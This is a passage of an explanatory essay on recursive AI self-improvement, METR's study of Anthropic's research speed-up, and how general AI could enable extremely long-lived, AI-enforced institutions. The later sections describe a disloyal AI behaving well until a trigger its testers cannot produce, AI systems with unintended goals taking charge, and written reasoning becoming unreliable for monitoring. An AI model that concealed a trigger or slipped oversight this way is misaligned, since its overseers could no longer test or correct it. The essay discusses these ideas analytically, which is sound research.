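Here *a* is the percentage change in the amount of improvement per year when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, leaving aside any help from AI. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. The other two numbers describe the help from AI. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the models' capabilities by *c* per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capabilities raises the yearly improvement by *b* per cent.

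Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2 and *c* is 2. The total is 0.8, so growth slows unless the company adds researchers or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 0.35, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up without more researchers or chips.

The feedback can also weaken later if research runs short of something AI cannot supply, perhaps human judgement, data or computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If computing power for experiments limits progress, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it.

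Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since companies began using AI agents to write code, though it has been rising. Compounded over ten points, gains of 9 per cent would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times for gains of 15 per cent.

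Two of these economists work at METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. In their METR note (2026), they call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of feedback, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Real growth cannot become infinite, so the result is stronger evidence that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal than it is for any particular date.

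### Did AI double Anthropic's pace?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if the company's models are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

Later that month Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company still thought in August that its models had not reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

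METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. It published its findings on 5 November, after studying internal test scores and confidential research for 11 weeks and interviewing the people who build the models. METR was confident that a faster increase in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of it.

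Both figures are uncertain. Rodriguez gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version. Outsiders must therefore rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, concluding in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little risk of catastrophe (METR, 2026).

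METR's best estimate of 1.9 is just below Anthropic's threshold of two, so the findings do not clearly contradict what Anthropic said in July. But in a document for prospective investors in early November, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the company has already met it.

Epoch AI suggests a different cause for faster progress. It found acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models first appeared in late 2024, so they were already in use for much of METR's comparison period, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as March 2024 to October 2025. They may explain the earlier acceleration better than the later one.

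Evidence from Anthropic's programmers supports the same conclusion as METR's study, but less strongly. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve, but some of his colleagues disagree.

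Even a true doubling would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. A tool that halves programming time might double the pace once and then produce no further speedup. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, but it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this assumes that the next gains will come as easily as the last ones, and the trend covers about a year at one company.

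### Would the leader pull away?

Faster research gives a company a larger lead only if its rivals do not speed up as well. Anthropic sped up from October 2025 but did not pull away from OpenAI on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's research seems to be changing in a similar way. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reports that OpenAI has rated a model "High" for self-improvement for the first time.

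Public scores don't always show a lead, though. According to Rodriguez, METR's data included three internal Anthropic models that were better than any the public had seen. A company that used its best models only for its own research could get further ahead before anyone outside noticed.

A lead can also stay the same in months while growing in capability. Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability six months after the leader, and any developer that reaches a certain level starts to improve ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches that level, the leader has spent six months at the faster pace and is ahead by what used to be five years of progress, though the follower is still only six months behind. A lag that hardly matters in 2026 could therefore matter much more if the feedback became strong.

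Another objection is that there may never be an identifiable first general AI. Models already do some intellectual work better than most people and other work badly, and they improve a little with each release. Two companies might pass a threshold within weeks of each other and disagree about where it was. This is a good reason to doubt that a single invention will decide the outcome. But the argument doesn't depend on such an invention, as long as one developer is ahead when leads start to grow.

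### From a lead to power

A company could be far ahead in AI research and still have little power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making model training more efficient, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. If only the narrow ones improved quickly, the leader would be very good at building AI but not much better than its rivals at developing weapons or medicines, or at earning money.

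The developer of a general AI could run as many copies as its chips allowed and set them to work on military planning, engineering or breaking into rivals' computers. The four-year American nuclear monopoly gave no comparable supply of labour, which is one reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from how little it achieved. But the copies would need chips and electricity, and factories to make what they designed. Building this capacity takes time, which rivals could use to respond.

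In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that growth could become so fast that even a small lead would soon turn into a decisive advantage. He expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others.

A company would find it harder than a country to fix the long-run future, because it depends on chips from other firms and on a government that can close it down or take it over. The Trump administration has already turned against Anthropic over military work, and a government that thought a company was about to dominate the world would have a much stronger reason to intervene. The country where the first developer is based might then be the early winner that matters in the end.

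Rivals may also act before the leader has secured its advantage, as France and Germany did over cables and Britain did over the bomb. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause conflicts that redirect its development. He is criticising forecasts in which people gradually lose power to AI without much resistance, but his argument applies here too. Countries that expected to fall permanently behind might sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten war, and the public might demand that the work stop.

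Some critics doubt that a developer's own values would matter much even if it succeeded. Companies train their models to do what customers will pay for, within limits set by law, and those that ignore their customers usually lose them. On this view, anyone who cares about the values of future AI should worry less about who runs the leading company and more about markets and regulation.

That describes the industry in 2026 fairly well. Competition led Anthropic to give up its promise to pause, and laws in Europe and California now shape what companies publish about safety. But customers and regulators have influence because companies need them, and a developer with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone will gain such an advantage, but it has little bearing on what would happen if someone did.

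### Institutions that serve fixed goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that general AI would make extremely long-lived institutions possible. It defines a feature of the world as locked in from a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Value lock-in is the lock-in of powerful actors' values.

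Their definition differs from the economic one, which depends on the cost of switching. A ruler might be able to change a law at no cost but would certainly never want to. Economists would not call that lock-in, but Finnveden and colleagues would, because the law's future is no longer in doubt. They would also count human extinction as lock-in.

An institution with fixed goals first has to preserve them. Written constitutions do this badly, because their authors cannot say how the text applies to inventions they never imagined. An institution with general AI could instead store an AI system that had spent years learning what the institution's founders wanted, and ask it about new cases.

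Keeping the stored system intact is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a file independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error at a given point. If a computer keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Keeping the copies on different continents also protects the system against fires and earthquakes.

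The institution then has to carry out its goals. Today it would need officials and soldiers, who have aims of their own. With general AI, it could give every essential job to systems that shared its goals. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability, and a dominant institution could ban cheaper, less reliable competitors and so take its time testing each system.

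If the problem stays unsolved, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge. The first developer would then have changed the long-run future without choosing the outcome.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AI to preserve a constitution. In his example, the power trains an AI system to understand the constitution and enforce it. It makes all military and police AI obey that system, which also stops anyone from building forces that don't. The power stores copies of the system in several places. As the AI systems in daily use learn and change, it runs a copy of the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

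Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI. A country whose own army was built to uphold the treaty might be unable to leave it, whereas members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice.

Such arrangements could attract dictators, but also people with good intentions, who might want, for example, to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation or to protect democracy from a future tyrant. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that these institutions are feasible, and do not estimate how likely anyone is to build them.

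### Why past regimes lost power

Many rulers have wanted to control the distant future, and none has managed it. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have overturned past regimes and explain why each might no longer do so.

| Source of change | Example | How general AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
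| Ageing and death | Successors to Soviet and Chinese leaders changed their policies | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology and ways of living | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could control new inventions, which might eventually run out |
| Rebellion | Armies have joined coups or let them succeed | AI soldiers that shared the regime's goals would do neither |

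Foreign countries can change a society without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns until American warships arrived in 1853, and Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer. Ending foreign influence would take either a world government or defence so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. MacAskill points out that past periods of strong defence, such as the age of castles, ended when someone invented a better way to attack.

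The evidence is mixed on how much the deaths of dictators matter. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age can remove them, so a longer life would help them much less than loyal soldiers would.

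MacAskill thinks immortality would matter more if combined with copying. If Stalin had been able to make AI copies of himself, he could have filled the party leadership, the police and the army with them. Rulers might also design the next generation. Most future minds may be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, so a dictator could create a population that sincerely approved of him and would never need watching. The same power could also do harm in a democracy. If moral progress depends partly on young people rejecting their parents' views, parents who could choose their children's values might end that progress without meaning to.

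People might even fix their own beliefs. A religious believer with good enough technology could choose to be certain of his faith forever, whatever evidence he later saw.

If nobody has redesigned the population, a regime might assign one AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that computing power similar to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching one person day and night would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than the world produces per person. They also report that the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. At the slowest of these rates, the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 after 20 years.

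A regime would have to deal with all four sources of change, because any one of them could still bring it down.

### How low the yearly risk must be

An institution can seem very stable and still have almost no chance of lasting a million years. If it has the same risk *p* of failing each year, its chance of surviving for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows the yearly risk at which an institution has a 50% chance of surviving for various periods.

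| Years | Yearly risk of failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00007%, or about 7 in 10 million |

A regime with an even chance of lasting 50 years would be long-lived by historical standards. If its yearly risk of ending stayed constant, it would have about one chance in a million of lasting 1,000 years.

Natural disasters alone might prevent an institution from lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently ending human civilisation this century, or about one in a million each year. At that rate, civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. A civilisation of machines should be hardier. After an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption, the main danger to people is that dust blocks the sun and crops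 fail, but AI systems could keep running on nuclear power.

The risk could start higher than this and fall later. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods, each twice as long as the last, add up to more than a million years. If the government had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 17 per cent chance of surviving them all. If that risk also halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and so on, it would have an 81 per cent chance.

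The result therefore depends mainly on how quickly a regime gets better at staying in power, and no past regime has kept improving for nearly that long. MacAskill suggests, however, that the American founders may have started such a process by accident. Some of their liberal values have survived for 250 years, and would last much longer if the United States won the race to advanced AI and wrote those values into institutions that AI enforced.

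### Can a learning system keep its goals?

An AI system may stop acting on a goal even if it has a perfect copy of it. The system has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns may change its goals. If engineers could store its goals separately from everything else it knows, they could protect the goals like any other file. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of AI.

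Finnveden and colleagues propose several remedies. The institution could often reset its systems to an earlier state, and have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could run many copies of the original system, give each the arguments in a different order and see whether they agreed. If a subject kept causing disagreement, the institution could forbid its systems to study it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

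Voting among copies works against random errors, because different copies make different mistakes, but it works much less well when the same argument misleads every copy in the same way. A civilisation that stopped progress too early could not leave Earth before the sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Testing can also fail, because a disloyal system could behave well until it saw a signal that its testers could not produce. The signal could be the two prime factors of a huge number, which a computer can check with one multiplication but may have no practical way of finding. To guard against this, the testers would need to understand the system's internal calculations well enough to detect its intentions. Finnveden and colleagues think testers could eventually do this with the help of AI. In 2026 developers were still far from this, and the systems' written reasoning, which they relied on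 instead, was becoming less dependable.

Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of this part of their argument than of the parts about storing information and preventing disruption. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long by allowing almost nothing to change.

### Control across space

An institution that spread to other stars could no longer supervise all its members, because a message from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Settlers might no longer be willing to obey an order by the time it arrived.

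Finnveden and colleagues reply that the settlers would not need orders, because each expedition could carry the same goals and the same procedure for settling disputes with the others. This makes it even more important that each copy is reliable. If 1,000 settlements each independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the original goals, the chance that all of them did would be 37 per cent.

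The consequences of a single failure would depend on how easily one star system could attack another. If attack were easy, a settlement whose goals had changed might conquer the rest, but if defence were much easier than attack, it would remain a local exception.

Strong defence could also make an early advantage last without any central control. MacAskill notes that whoever first claimed a star system might keep it indefinitely, so the most powerful groups at the time of settlement could end up owning most of the galaxy. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so groups could start claiming star systems soon after a burst of AI-driven growth. The result might be many separate societies with different values. Finnveden and colleagues would still call that lock-in if the societies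 had spread too far apart ever to act together.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill thinks events this century will reduce the expected variance in the future's value by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the long-run future could only be good or bad, and each was equally likely now, a fall of a third would move the odds to about 79 to 21 by 2100, toward either good or bad.

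He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, including AI-enforced institutions, concentrated power, immortality and the settlement of space. Several of these could happen even if the first developer of general AI gained no lasting lead, so the share that depends on who develops it first must be smaller than a third.

MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation from the mechanisms he describes. It relies partly on Metaculus forecasts, which in 2025 put the chance of general AI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. Even if he is right, about two-thirds of the variance would remain at the end of the century.
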